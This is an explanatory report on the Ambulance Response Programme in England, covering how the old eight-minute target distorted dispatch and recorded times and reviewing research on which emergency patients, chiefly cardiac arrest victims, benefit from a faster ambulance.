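# The Ambulance Response Programme in England and the evidence on which emergency calls benefit from speed

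## How did English ambulances respond to 999 calls before 2017, and what was wrong with the eight-minute target?

The Ambulance Response Programme changed how ambulance services in England rank and answer calls to 999, the UK's emergency number. NHS England, which oversees the country's National Health Service, set it up in 2015, tested it on more than 14 million calls, and recommended it for the whole country in July 2017. Until then, ambulance services had one headline target of reaching 75% of their more urgent calls within eight minutes, and about half of all calls counted as more urgent. The programme replaced this target with four categories of urgency, each with its own time standard. The change drew on research that had found a clear benefit from a faster ambulance for only a small share of patients, chiefly people whose hearts had stopped, and on a growing belief that trying to reach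 everyone else quickly was making the service worse.

Ten regional ambulance trusts respond to 999 calls in England, with separate arrangements for the Isle of Wight. *NHS Ambulance Services* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that in 2015–16 the trusts took 9.4 million calls, plus 1.3 million transfers from NHS 111, the telephone line for less urgent problems. They attended 6.6 million incidents in person. The report also found that the service was under strain for reasons that had little to do with any target. Over the four years to 2015–16, calls and transfers rose by 30% while income for urgent and emergency work rose by 16%. A tenth of paramedic posts were vacant in 2015, and crews lost about 500,000 hours a year to slow turnarounds at hospitals.

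### One call, and where the clock ran

Suppose a woman rang 999 in 2015 because her husband had chest pain. A BT operator answered and connected her to the local ambulance trust's control room, whose telephone system logged the moment of connection. A call handler took the address and then read out scripted questions from one of two systems. NHS Pathways takes the handler through the patient's symptoms, checking for the most dangerous possibilities first, and ends in a "DX code". AMPDS, the Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System, starts from the caller's chief complaint and ends in a code called a "determinant". Either way, the result is a disposition, a statement of what kind of help the patient needs and how soon, which determined the call's category.

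As soon as the handler had confirmed the address, a dispatcher could send a vehicle, or the software could send one automatically, while the handler was still asking the questions that led to a disposition.

If a call proved to be a Red 1, meaning a cardiac arrest or something close to it, the official clock was counted from the moment the call connected. For every other call, it started when the handler identified the problem, a dispatcher assigned a vehicle, or 60 seconds passed, whichever came first. The chest pain would probably have made this call a Red 2, so the eight minutes would have started within a minute of connection.

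The clock stopped when the first responder sent by the service reached the scene. Under the December 2015 version of NHS England's *Ambulance Quality Indicators Specification Guidance* (2013), an ambulance with a tracking device counted as having arrived when it came within 200 metres of the patient, so the clock could stop while the crew was still in the street below a twelfth-floor flat. A paramedic in a car, on a motorbike or on a bicycle could also stop the clock, as could a firefighter or a volunteer with first-aid training who carried a defibrillator, the machine that shocks a heart back into rhythm. If there was violence at the address, a crew could stop the clock at an agreed meeting point nearby. The clock could also stop before any responder arrived if the call handler confirmed that a defibrillator was at the patient's side with somebody willing to use it. This last rule ended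 in 2017, and under NHS England's *Post-ARP Ambulance Systems Indicators* (2022) a bystander with a defibrillator no longer stops the clock.

Most of what mattered to the patient happened after the first responder arrived. The responder assessed and treated the patient, and if the patient needed a hospital and the responder had come by motorbike, they both waited for an ambulance. The ambulance crew then took the patient to hospital, where they were supposed to hand over to staff within 15 minutes and have the vehicle ready within another 15. In 2015–16, only 58% of handovers were completed within 15 minutes. The National Audit Office put the average job on a Red call at 88 minutes from start to finish, up from 75 four years earlier.

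About 10% of calls ended with telephone advice from a clinician and no visit, which the service calls "hear and treat". Of the incidents that crews attended, 38% ended without a journey to hospital.

### How eight minutes became the measure

*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) traces ambulance time standards to 1974, when the NHS took over ambulance services from local authorities and found that response times varied between areas for no good reason. An operational research consultancy developed the first standards. Crews in metropolitan areas were expected to reach half of emergency calls within 7 minutes and 95% within 14; elsewhere the limits were 8 and 20 minutes. These standards stayed largely unchanged for twenty years and applied equally to a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle.

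After a review in 1996, trusts had to start sorting calls into category A (possibly immediately life-threatening), category B (serious) and category C (neither). They were to reach 75% of category A calls within eight minutes by March 2001, and 95% of the rest within 14 minutes in towns or 19 in rural areas. Officials estimated that meeting the eight-minute target could save up to 1,800 heart attack patients under 75 each year.

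From April 2008 the clock for these calls started when the call was connected. Before that it had started only once the handler had the details, so crews now had to arrive about 90 seconds sooner, on average, to get the same score. One benefit was that calls were answered faster. In London the share picked up within five seconds rose from 40% to 95% in five years. The National Audit Office's *Transforming NHS ambulance services* (2011), which gives these figures, also blamed the new clock for some of the surplus dispatching described in the next part of this section. In April 2011 the Department of Health abolished category B and its target and introduced clinical indicators, such as survival after cardiac arrest, alongside the eight-minute figure. In mid-2012 category A was split into Red 1 and Red 2, and everything else became Green.

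The table shows the system just before the reform. Its figures come from NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme*, the July 2017 letter in which Sir Bruce Keogh, the medical director, asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to replace that system.

| Category | Typical problems | Share of calls | National standard | When the clock started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway | 3% | 75% within 8 minutes | On connection to the ambulance service |
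| Red 2 | Stroke, heart attack | 47% | 75% within 8 minutes | When the handler identified the problem, when a dispatcher sent a vehicle, or after 60 seconds, whichever came first |
| Green | Abdominal pain, minor wounds | 50% | None | As for Red 2 |

In all three rows the first arrival stopped the clock. Red calls had a second standard that, if the patient needed transport, a vehicle able to provide it should arrive within 19 minutes in 95% of cases. Green calls had only whatever targets each trust agreed locally.

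The share of calls with an eight-minute target grew from 29% in 2009–10, when they were classed as category A, to half by 2017, when they were classed as Red 1 or Red 2. Even in 2009–10 only about 10% of callers had a life-threatening condition, and the systems used to question callers erred heavily on the side of caution. The definitions changed in between, so the two shares are not quite comparable, but nobody has suggested that the population had become that much sicker. By 2017 trusts had to try to reach one caller in two within eight minutes.

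By 2015–16 the trusts were missing the target. They reached 72.5% of Red 1 calls in time that year, and West Midlands was the only one of the ten trusts to meet all three Red standards. In October 2016 the national figures were 67.3% for Red 1 and 62.9% for Red 2. The National Audit Office attributes much of the decline to rising demand, queues at hospitals and staff shortages. But the way trusts tried to meet the target also tied up vehicles they were short of.

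### How the target misdirected vehicles

Call handlers often could not establish what was wrong with a patient by telephone within 60 seconds, but the eight-minute clock was running by then regardless. Waiting for the questions to be finished used up time the vehicle needed to travel, so dispatchers sent one first and found out later whether the patient needed it.

NHS England's rules made this even safer for the trust. If a crew reached the patient before the call handler had assigned a code, the call was automatically classed as Red 2. A crew that arrives that early has usually taken only a few minutes, so nearly all such calls must have met the eight-minute target, whatever was wrong with the patient. Some of these patients could presumably have been helped entirely by telephone. In 2015–16 a call closed by telephone advice cost £34 on average, and treatment at the scene cost £181.

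The target also gave dispatchers a reason to send more than one vehicle to a call. Half of all calls had the same deadline, and dispatchers could not be certain which vehicle would get through the traffic first. They could improve the odds of arriving in time by sending two or three and cancelling the slower ones, which the service calls a stand-down. In 2009–10 trusts sent more than 10 million vehicles to 6.42 million incidents and cancelled over 2 million of them en route. About 7.9 million arrived, roughly 1.5 million more than one per incident. By 2015–16 stand-downs had reached 3.7 million, for 6.6 million incidents attended. The two stand-down totals may not follow exactly the same definition, but that is unlikely to explain a near-doubling when attended incidents hardly grew. Keogh wrote in his letter that one ambulance in four turned back before reaching the scene.

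Some of this sending and standing down of extra vehicles was good practice. A cardiac arrest needs more than one responder, and a control room should be able to divert a crew from a patient with a sore back to a choking child. The best evidence that much of it was not good practice is the variation between trusts. In 2015–16 one trust stood down a vehicle in 4% of its incidents and another did so in 46%. Medical need does not vary elevenfold between English regions, and every trust had the same national target, so the difference must have come mainly from local dispatch policy. The target gave managers a reason to send surplus vehicles but evidently did not force them to, since the trust at 4% had found another way to work with it. The practice was also years old by then. *Ambulance calls and cancellations* (2009), a study of one large county trust, found that a big increase in cancellations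 accounted for most of an apparent surge in its emergency calls.

The target also distorted the choice of vehicle. Any vehicle with a trained responder aboard could stop the clock, so a car or motorbike met the target as well as an ambulance did, and better in heavy traffic, but it could not carry a patient. This hardly matters in the first minutes of a cardiac arrest, when the patient needs a defibrillator and somebody to use it. It matters a lot for a stroke, because the treatment is in a specialist hospital unit and a paramedic on a motorbike can do little except confirm the problem and wait. NHS England told ministers that a quarter of patients who needed hospital treatment had their clock stopped by a vehicle that could not take them there. *Major policy change to improve ambulance response and efficiency in the NHS*, an account by the University of Sheffield, whose researchers evaluated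 the reform, gives a slightly better figure, with about 80% of such patients getting the right vehicle first time.

Keogh called the resulting delays "hidden waits". They were not entirely hidden, because the 19-minute standard applied to Red patients who needed transport, which his letter does not mention. But that standard was loose. If a motorbike reached a stroke patient after seven minutes and an ambulance after eighteen, the trust had met both standards, even though the patient had waited eighteen minutes for the vehicle that could help. No equivalent national standard covered Green patients.

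Trusts did not necessarily need a fleet of cars to hit the target. West Midlands, the only trust to meet all three standards in 2015–16, had one of the highest ratios of ambulances to cars in the country and aimed to have a paramedic on every vehicle. It also closed a smaller share of calls by telephone than any other trust, about 5%. The auditors did not present this as a model for other trusts. Neither they nor the trusts knew which arrangement was best, and it probably differs between cities and rural counties.

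### The edge at eight minutes

NHS England defined a response within eight minutes as "eight minutes zero seconds or less", so a response that took eight minutes and one second counted as the same failure as one that took half an hour.

Suppose a control room has one free ambulance and two Red 2 patients, both covered by the eight-minute target. The first has been waiting nine minutes and the ambulance could reach him in three. The second has just rung and is seven minutes away. Sending the ambulance to the first patient ends a twelve-minute wait but misses the target. Sending it to the second meets the target, and the first patient's wait can then grow to twenty or thirty minutes without making the trust's percentage any worse. A decent dispatcher would often ignore the target. Managers deciding where to station vehicles for the day may have found the published score harder to ignore. Staff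 alleged that some trusts kept ambulances in dense areas, where most calls could be reached within eight minutes, at the expense of rural patients.

Because the standard was 75%, a trust could also miss a quarter of its Red calls, by any margin, and still pass. This allowed some very long waits. In 2015–16, crews reached 99% of Red calls within 23 minutes in Yorkshire and within 45 minutes in the rural South West. Trusts did report the time within which they reached 95% of Red 1 calls, but there was no target for it. In 2017 the auditors recommended that trusts publish their "tail breaches", the cases where a crew arrived long after the target time.

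The eight-minute target did not cover Green calls, and Green patients waited longer as a result. When a dispatcher sent three vehicles to one Red 2 call, a Green patient, such as an elderly woman on the floor with a sore hip, had to wait until one was free. Trusts set their own local targets for Green calls, but the ten trusts met only 11 of 33 in 2015–16. According to Keogh, response times for Green patients, who were half of callers, doubled in some trusts in two years.

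### What happened to the recorded times

The eight-minute target gave English ambulance trusts a reason to manipulate their records, because missing it had consequences. From 2002 to 2005 the government publicly rated each trust from zero to three stars, and the eight-minute figure weighed heavily in the rating. A trust that fell below 65% got no stars, and its chief executive risked losing the job. Wales had the same target without star ratings, as did Scotland and Northern Ireland, which adopted it later. Bevan and Hamblin treated this difference as a natural experiment.

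The ratings worked, according to the reported figures. Three English trusts met the eight-minute target in 2000–01, and 26 out of 31 did in 2004–05. The other three UK countries stayed below 60%, and Wales lowered its target after missing it, first to 65% and then to 60%. The ratings did not cover whether English trusts reached category B and C calls within eight minutes, and performance on that measure did not change over the same years.

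How much of the gain was real? The Commission for Health Improvement, the inspectorate of the time, looked at how recorded response times were distributed, in an analysis on which Hamblin worked. Honest times should tail off raggedly, with about as many calls just over eight minutes as the slope of the curve would lead one to expect. In some trusts the curve fell off a cliff at eight minutes, and in one there was a dramatic spike exactly there. To test this the analysts fitted a line to the calls between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict how many there should be between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the record. Most of the suspicious trusts had fewer calls in that next minute than chance would allow. Staff had been "correcting" late times by hand, and the practice turned up in around a third of trusts. (One trust had a spike at every whole minute, which was just people rounding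 to the nearest minute.)

The commission estimated that corrections had raised a trust's score by at most 6%, while scores had improved by up to 20% since 1999, so corrections could not account for most of the gain. Bevan and Hamblin were more troubled by two problems that would not show up as a spike in the recorded times. Trusts started the clock at different moments, and they used their own discretion in defining category A, so the share of calls they put into it varied fivefold. A trust could therefore raise its percentage by being selective about which calls it put in category A, without sending vehicles any faster. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms did this call by call, upgrading the ones they could reach in time, but the inspectors found hard evidence of it only once.

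Despite earlier warnings, a government audit in 2006 found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record their response times accurately. Control room staff in Wiltshire, which inspectors had already named as one of the worst offenders, altered the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Staff elsewhere had told the inspectors that to arrive in 8.01 minutes "and save the patient" counted as a failure under the target.

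This evidence dates from the years of category A and does not show that anyone was falsifying Red times in 2015. That year's rules do suggest that their writers were worried about manipulation. Staff could not change a call's category once a responder had arrived. If a dispatcher asked a crew to head towards an incident, the computer had to show the crew as allocated, which started the clock. A nearby public defibrillator did not by itself stop the clock.

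Bevan and Hamblin thought that a target gets ignored if missing it has no consequences, as in Wales, and tempts people to cheat if it does, so whoever designs a target must design the checks for cheating at the same time. They did not conclude that targets are a mistake. Keogh's complaint in 2017 was different, because most of what he described (early dispatch, vehicles racing to calls and the use of motorbikes) broke no rules.

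### What a fast response costs

The average Red job makes an ambulance unavailable for other calls for 88 minutes, and the drive to the patient takes less than a tenth of that time. A surplus vehicle that turns back after five minutes loses far less time, but it has driven away from where it was best placed to answer the next call. One that arrives second and stays loses more. Keogh wrote that hundreds of thousands of patients a year failed to get an immediate response because of this sort of dispatching, and that ending it would free up to 15,000 responses a week, an estimate based on the trials.

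Every emergency run also puts crews, pedestrians and people in other cars at risk, whether or not the patient benefits. Crews drive fast, pass red lights and rely on other drivers to notice and get out of the way, and some drivers do not. In 2015–16, trusts sent out and then stood down 3.7 million vehicles, and patients gained nothing from those vehicles because they never arrived.

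## Which patients are helped when an ambulance arrives minutes sooner?

The eight-minute standard rested mainly on evidence about cardiac arrest, which is rare. In February 2026 English crews tried to resuscitate 2,442 people whose outcome is known, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) of 9 July. The service dealt with 737,526 incidents that month (NHS England, *AQI Statistical Note*, 12 March 2026), so roughly one incident in 300 involved a resuscitation attempt. There is good evidence that single minutes matter for these patients. Heart attacks and strokes are urgent too, but the relevant period is two or three hours and ends in hospital.

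### What a crew can do in the first minutes

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, so no fresh oxygen reaches the brain. The patient loses consciousness within seconds, and brain cells start to die after a few minutes. Often the heart is still quivering because its muscle fibres are contracting out of step, a rhythm called ventricular fibrillation. A shock from a defibrillator stops all the fibres at once and gives the heart's natural pacemaker a chance to take over. But the quivering uses up the muscle's remaining energy, and after some minutes it fades to a flat line, which a shock cannot correct.

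Chest compressions maintain a fraction of normal blood flow, which slows the damage to the brain and keeps the heart in a state that a shock can still correct. They seldom restart the heart on their own. An ambulance crew can take over the compressions, deliver the shock, and add advanced life support, which means securing the airway and giving drugs such as adrenaline.

When an airway is blocked, the heart keeps beating at first, but the blood carries less and less oxygen until the patient passes out and, some minutes later, the heart stops. Before then, clearing the airway can cure the patient almost instantly. Back blows or abdominal thrusts often shift the object, and a paramedic can look into the throat with a lighted blade and remove it with forceps. Once the heart has stopped, the outlook is much worse, partly because an arrest caused by lack of oxygen seldom starts with fibrillation,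 so a defibrillator can seldom help. *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) reports that 18 people in south-west England had a cardiac arrest after a call about choking, and none regained a pulse. Eighteen cases are weak evidence, and the count excludes everyone whose airway was cleared in time, but the result fits the physiology, which implies that faster help matters most before the heart stops.

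### How much survival a minute is worth

Researchers in King County, Washington, put numbers on these steps in 1993. They took 1,667 patients with heart disease whose hearts had gone into ventricular fibrillation before any crew arrived, and worked out how long each had waited, from the moment of collapse, for compressions, for a first shock and for advanced care. A straight line fitted the results:

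survival (%) = 67 − 2.3 × minutes to compressions − 1.1 × minutes to first shock − 2.1 × minutes to advanced care

The 67% is the survival rate if all three treatments begin at the moment of collapse, so about a third of even these patients would die with perfect care. If nobody treats the patient, all three delays grow together and survival falls by 5.5 percentage points a minute.

If a man collapses in his kitchen, a neighbour starts compressions after two minutes, and a crew gives a shock at six minutes and starts advanced care at eight, the formula puts his chance of survival at 67 − 4.6 − 6.6 − 16.8, or 39%. If nobody starts compressions until the crew arrives at ten minutes, with the shock at eleven and advanced care at thirteen, his chance is 67 − 23 − 12.1 − 27.3, or just under 5%. The table adds three cases in between.

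| Case | Compressions (min) | First shock (min) | Advanced care (min) | Predicted survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast crew, neighbour helps | 2 | 6 | 8 | 39% |
| Fast crew, nobody helps | 5 | 6 | 8 | 32% |
| Slow crew, neighbour helps and fetches a public defibrillator | 2 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Slow crew, neighbour helps | 2 | 11 | 13 | 23% |
| Slow crew, nobody helps | 10 | 11 | 13 | 5% |

The neighbour's chest compressions raise the patient's chance of survival by 18 points when the ambulance is slow but only 7 when it is fast, because they help for as long as the crew is absent. If there is also a public defibrillator, a patient with a slow crew does nearly as well as one with a fast crew and no bystander help. So how much each further minute of delay reduces the expected chance of survival depends on who else is in the room. If a man is alone with his wife and she is too frightened to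 press on his chest, every minute of the ambulance's journey lowers his chance by the full 5.5 points.

The formula is only a rough tool. For an untreated patient, it predicts that the chance of survival reaches zero after about twelve minutes and then turns negative. Twelve minutes matches the usual clinical view of when an untreated patient can no longer be saved, but some people survive longer waits than a straight line allows. *Estimating effectiveness of cardiac arrest interventions* (1997) replaced the line with a logistic curve, which flattens out near zero, and fitted it to two series of 1,667 and 205 arrests. The three individual coefficients are probably less reliable than their total, because a crew that arrives late delays every treatment it provides.

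The times also run from collapse to treatment, which is longer than the official response time, so when the official time is eight minutes, treatment may start eleven minutes after the collapse.

### Outside the best cases

The King County patients were the kind most likely to survive. NHS England tracks a similar group, people whose collapse somebody saw, whose arrest probably began in the heart, and whose first recorded heart rhythm could be treated with a shock. In February 2026 this group made up 357 of the 2,442 resuscitated patients, and 27% of them were alive after 30 days, compared with 9% of all resuscitated patients. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) of 16 April gives slightly higher figures for November 2025, 31% and 10%.

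Studies that include nearly all cardiac arrest patients still find that response time affects survival, though survival is lower overall than in studies of selected patients. *Effect of reducing ambulance response times on deaths from out of hospital cardiac arrest* (2001) covers 13,822 arrests from heart disease in Scotland between 1991 and 1998. Crews did not witness these arrests but reached the patients within 15 minutes. Of the 10,554 patients with complete records, 6% left hospital alive. Shorter response times were associated with better survival after adjustment for other factors. The analysis excluded about a quarter of cases for missing data, which could bias the result if, for example, crews filled in forms less carefully for patients who were plainly dead.

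In a more recent study, *Response Time Threshold for Predicting Outcomes of Patients with Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Huang, Ho and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 6,742 adults from 2015 to 2019 in Kaohsiung, a Taiwanese city of 2.8 million people. Of these patients, 224 (3.3%) survived to leave hospital. After they adjusted for age, sex, witnesses, place, bystander compressions, the crew's training and the use of a defibrillator, each minute off the response time was associated with 22% higher odds of survival (95% confidence interval 14% to 30%). Odds are the number of survivors divided by the number of deaths, so 22% higher odds would lift survival from 3.3% to about 4.0%. The gain would be much larger for patients with a better initial chance, at about four percentage points a minute for those starting from 27%, the English survival rate for witnessed, shockable arrests.

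Huang and colleagues also looked for the response time that best separated those who lived from those who died, and found it was 6.2 minutes. It was 7.2 minutes for arrests in public places and 4.2 when nobody had seen the collapse. The data don't support treating any of these times as a deadline. Survivors had waited 5.8 minutes on average and the others 7.0, so the two groups overlap heavily, and response time scored 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. When the researchers tried cut-offs of 5.2, 6.2 and 7.2 minutes, the advantage of arriving inside the limit grew steadily from one to the next, whereas a real threshold at 6.2 minutes would have produced a peak there. Survival just gets worse as time passes, and there was no better reason to treat the eight-minute target as a natural boundary.

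Bystander compressions shifted the best response-time cut-off by 0.2 minutes in Kaohsiung, but by one minute, from 6.5 to 7.5, in a Japanese study of 204,277 witnessed arrests cited by Huang and colleagues. The Taiwanese records do not include when the bystander started compressions or how well they did them. Compressions that start after five minutes and are too gentle help much less than those that start at once.

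Sweden offers the best evidence that survival after cardiac arrest depends on more than ambulance speed. *Spotlight on Research*, a column in a journal for paramedics, describes a study of more than 20,000 cardiac arrests there between 2008 and 2017, in which survival at 30 days fell as response times lengthened from under six minutes to over fifteen. Yet over thirty years Swedish response times had doubled and survival had risen substantially. Within any one year, patients whom crews reached sooner did better, but other changes improved everyone's chances over time, presumably more people trained in compressions, more defibrillators in public places and better hospital care.

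### The price of a minute

A team of English researchers studied whether reaching these patients faster was worth the money. They followed patients from four ambulance services between 1996 and 2001 and published the results in 2011. Of 1,161 people in cardiac arrest, 30 (2.6%) survived to leave hospital. Among those whose arrest no crew had witnessed, a response one minute faster raised the odds of survival by an estimated 24%. The confidence interval was wide, from 4% to 48%, because the estimate is based on 19 survivors. Fifteen of them had a recorded response time of eight minutes or less, and the other four had waited between eight and twelve minutes.

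The recorded times come from years in which some control rooms were "correcting" late arrivals, and the researchers acknowledged that this could have made responses look faster than they were. If so, some patients who waited nine or ten minutes were recorded as waiting eight, which would make the benefit of each minute saved look smaller than it was. The estimate is still close to the Taiwanese one and to the 23% found in an earlier Canadian study.

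A typical service estimated in 1998 that cutting its average response time by one second cost £28,000 a year, or £1.68 million for a full minute. Across the 32 services then in England and Wales, a one-minute cut would cost about £54 million a year. Raising survival from 2.6% to 3.2% among the 24,936 people a year on whom crews attempted resuscitation would save 149 lives. Each survivor would gain an average of 3.72 quality-adjusted life years, meaning years of life marked down for poor health. The NHS was then willing to pay £20,000 to £30,000 for one such year, so the lives saved would justify spending £11 million to £17 million a year. The researchers concluded that speeding up all responses to help people already in arrest was unlikely to be a cost-effective use of NHS money unless it brought substantial other benefits.

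This conclusion is less robust than it looks because it depends on the survival rate, and a 24% improvement saves few lives when few patients survive. Turner and colleagues applied the same 24% to more recent figures of 28,729 arrests a year and 7.9% survival. London had saved 30 seconds in recognising probable arrests on the telephone, and they estimated a potential benefit of 272 lives a year if every service matched this and the ambulances actually arrived 30 seconds sooner. On the same basis, a full minute would save over 500 lives a year, and the £54 million would buy life years at about £27,000 each, within the range the NHS was willing to pay. The £54 million is a 1998 price, so the true cost today must be a good deal higher. But a minute of ambulance time becomes worth more as bystanders and hospitals get better at their part, at least until so many bystanders have defibrillators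 that the crew's arrival stops mattering much.

The £54 million also pays for a faster ambulance for everybody, including people with sprained wrists. Turner and colleagues counted 4,913 cardiac arrests among 845,350 calls to four services, or 0.6%. If control rooms could identify those calls early, they could get ambulances to them a minute sooner without speeding up the rest, at a small part of the cost. The 2017 reform was based largely on the hope that control rooms could do this.

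### When the heart stops in front of the crew

In the English study, patients whose hearts stopped after the ambulance crew reached them were much more likely to survive. Of these 58 patients, 8 survived (14%), compared with 19 of the 1,054 whose arrest the crew had not witnessed (1.8%). With only 58 patients, the true survival rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%, but even 7% is about four times the rate for the second group. Among patients with ventricular fibrillation, 5 of 20 survived when the crew witnessed the arrest, compared with 15 of 395 when they did not.

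The crew's presence explains much of this. Compressions start within seconds and the defibrillator is already in the room, so the patient's expected survival is near the top of the King County line. Selection explains some of it too, because a person who has time to ring 999 before collapsing may have a more treatable heart problem than someone who is found collapsed. The researchers concluded that responding quickly to people in immediate danger of an arrest may do at least as much good as responding quickly to those who have already had one.

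Turner and colleagues give data from the South Western ambulance trust for February 2015 to March 2016. The trust recorded the problem that the handler noted at the start of each call, whether the patient had a cardiac arrest, whether a crew was present when it happened, and whether the heart started pumping again on its own, which clinicians call return of spontaneous circulation (ROSC). Patients need ROSC to survive, but many who reach it still die in hospital. The table gives five of the problem groups.

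| Problem noted at the start of the call | Calls | Cardiac arrests | Patients with ROSC | Share of arrests with a crew on scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 (not breathing, or similar) | 14,910 | 2,728 | 119 (4.4%) | 3.9% |
| Unconscious, other | 18,053 | 383 | 27 (7.1%) | 26.6% |
| Breathing problems | 40,700 | 234 | 20 (8.6%) | 50.9% |
| Chest pain, heart problem or upper back pain | 44,060 | 118 | 22 (18.6%) | 48.3% |
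| Fitting | 11,892 | 31 | 6 (19.4%) | 32.3% |

Patients in the top-priority group, Red 1, had the worst chance of getting their circulation back, and those who had called about chest pain had one of the best. Nearly half of the chest pain arrests happened with a crew on scene, and 22% on the way to hospital, whereas in the Red 1 group most hearts had stopped before anyone called. Crews also went to 452 people in arrest after calls that handlers had logged as an unexpected death. None of them regained a pulse, so although they were among the sickest patients, they probably had among the least to gain from speed.

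So a ranking by danger differs from a ranking by benefit. Even at a 4.4% success rate, though, a minute saved on a Red 1 call does far more good, on average, than a minute saved on a chest pain call, so the percentages don't justify putting chest pain first. In more than 44,000 chest pain calls, only about 35 patients arrested before a crew arrived, and those are the only arrests that an earlier ambulance could have turned into witnessed ones. The Red 1 group had about 2,600 such arrests in fewer than 15,000 calls. The chest pain figures do support getting a crew to the patient reasonably early and keeping it there, because the defibrillator must be to hand when the heart stops, and nobody can tell in advance which of several hundred callers will need it.

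The 4.4% may be too low because the South Western figures seem to include people who were already beyond resuscitation when the crew arrived. Across England in February 2026, 28% of patients had a pulse on arrival at hospital, counting only those whom crews tried to resuscitate. Later data from the South Western trust, covering four weeks, gave 14.3% for calls that handlers identified as an arrest or close to one, and calls for chest pain and breathing problems again had the highest rates.

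### Heart attack and stroke

A heart attack can cause a cardiac arrest, but it is a different event. A clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart muscle, and the muscle beyond the clot slowly dies while the rest of the heart keeps beating. In STEMI, the type that most needs speed, a specialist reopens the artery by threading a catheter into it and inflating a small balloon. Only certain hospitals can do this. The first responder can record the heart's electrical trace, give aspirin and stand by with a defibrillator, but the artery stays blocked until the patient reaches the catheter laboratory.

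The 2017 reform therefore set a standard of 150 minutes for the whole journey, from the 999 call to the reopening of the artery. NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) of 11 June reports that in January 2026 the average time from call to catheter was 155 minutes and nine in ten patients were treated within 212 minutes, the slowest times since December 2024.

*Rising system delays in STEMI reperfusion*, an analysis of ten years of the UK's national heart attack audit, found that the share of patients treated within 150 minutes of the call fell from 69.7% to 54.7%. The share treated within 90 minutes of reaching the hospital fell much less, from 76.7% to 71%. Most of the added delay must therefore have come before patients reached the hospital, in the wait for an ambulance, the time at the patient's home and the drive.

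According to the same analysis, every 30 minutes of delay raises the risk of death by up to 7%. That is presumably a relative increase, so that a 10% risk would become 10.7%. Even if it means seven more deaths in every hundred patients, half an hour of delay in a heart attack raises the risk of death only about as much as 80 seconds in an untreated cardiac arrest. The harm is still serious, and it is common because so many patients wait too long. A service can reduce it by cutting delay at any point in the chain of care, and arriving within eight minutes has no special importance.

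Stroke is similar, but the hospital must do a CT scan before it can give thrombolysis, a drug treatment that dissolves clots. Most strokes come from a clot in the brain and a minority from a bleed, which thrombolysis would make worse, and the two can look identical at the bedside. The standard from 2017 is 180 minutes from the call to hospital treatment.

In March 2026, stroke patients reached hospital an average of 88 minutes after the 999 call and were scanned an average of 70 minutes after arrival, according to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026) of 13 August. The average total of 158 minutes from call to scan is within the standard, but many patients wait longer than the standard allows. Patients who received thrombolysis got it 60 minutes after arrival, sooner than the average scan, because hospitals prioritise these clear and recent cases.

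The national stroke audit, SSNAP, reported a median wait for a scan of 36 minutes in its *Report Brief* for October to December 2025. That is about half the average, so a minority of patients must be waiting for hours. Some of these are probably people whose stroke nobody recognised at first.

The wait for the ambulance is a modest part of the delay. In March 2026 the average response to a Category 2 call, which covers most strokes and heart attacks, was 26 minutes. If stroke patients waited about that long, the response took up less than a third of the 88 minutes before they reached hospital, and the crew spent the remaining hour assessing them, moving them to the ambulance and driving. An ambulance that came five minutes sooner would bring the scan forward by five minutes, provided that it could carry the patient. Hospitals have not been getting faster either. Since August 2017 the monthly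 average time from arrival to thrombolysis has stayed between 52 and 64 minutes.

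## Does a faster ambulance change outcomes for other callers?

Cardiac arrests make up well under 1% of 999 calls, so the value of the eight-minute target depended mostly on whether a faster response helps other callers. Turner and colleagues reviewed the research at the start of their evaluation and concluded that nobody had shown that shorter response times reduce deaths, either among emergency patients in general or among people with life-threatening conditions other than cardiac arrest. They cited one British study and three American ones, of which the largest is *Paramedic Response Time* by Pons, Haukoos and colleagues (2005).

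In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means both groups were equally likely to die, and the figures in brackets are the 95% confidence interval.

| Study | Patients | Groups compared | Deaths in the first group against the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK report to the Department of Health, 2006 | 12,319 with emergencies considered life-threatening | Over 8 minutes, under 8 | No difference after adjustment |
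| Denver, injured patients, 2002 | 3,490 | Over 8 minutes, under 8 | Adjusted odds ratio 0.81 (0.43 to 1.52) |
| Pons and colleagues, Denver | 9,559 of all kinds | Under 8 minutes, over 8 | Adjusted odds ratio 1.06 (0.80 to 1.42) |
| The same | The same | Under 4 minutes, over 4 | Adjusted odds ratio 0.70 (0.52 to 0.95) |
| US county of 750,000 people, 2009 | 746 with life-threatening calls | Over 10:59 minutes, under 10:59 | 20% against 18%, unadjusted |

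The 2017 evaluation reports the conclusion of the UK study, which Turner led, without the size of the difference or the margin of error, so readers cannot tell how large a benefit the study might have missed. The American researchers did publish margins of error, which are wide. For injured patients in Denver, the results are consistent with a wait of more than eight minutes halving the odds of death or raising them by half.

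The county study came closest to directly testing whether slower responses made no difference to survival. The county's contract required the ambulance service to reach 90% of life-threatening calls within 10 minutes 59 seconds. The researchers compared all 373 patients who had waited longer than that in 2004 with 373 chosen at random from those who had not. They decided in advance to count a gap of up to five percentage points as no real difference. Survival differed by two points, but the confidence interval ran from six points worse for the late group to four points better, so the result narrowly missed their standard for showing no difference. Six extra deaths per hundred patients would be a third more than the 18 per hundred in the prompt group. Crews performed critical procedures, such as putting a tube into the windpipe, about equally often in both groups (48% and 45%), which is some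 evidence that the late patients had not deteriorated while they waited.

### The benefit below four or five minutes

Pons and colleagues started from 34,111 emergency responses in Denver in 1998. They could follow only patients whom paramedics took to one public hospital, about a third of the total, and they had full records for 9,559. They adjusted for age, sex, severity of illness, time at the scene and time on the road. Arriving within eight minutes made no detectable difference to survival, and neither did each extra minute of response time (odds ratio 1.01). However, patients reached within four minutes had 30% lower odds of dying. Turner and colleagues mention this result but conclude in the same paragraph that no such benefit had ever been found, which slightly overstates the case.

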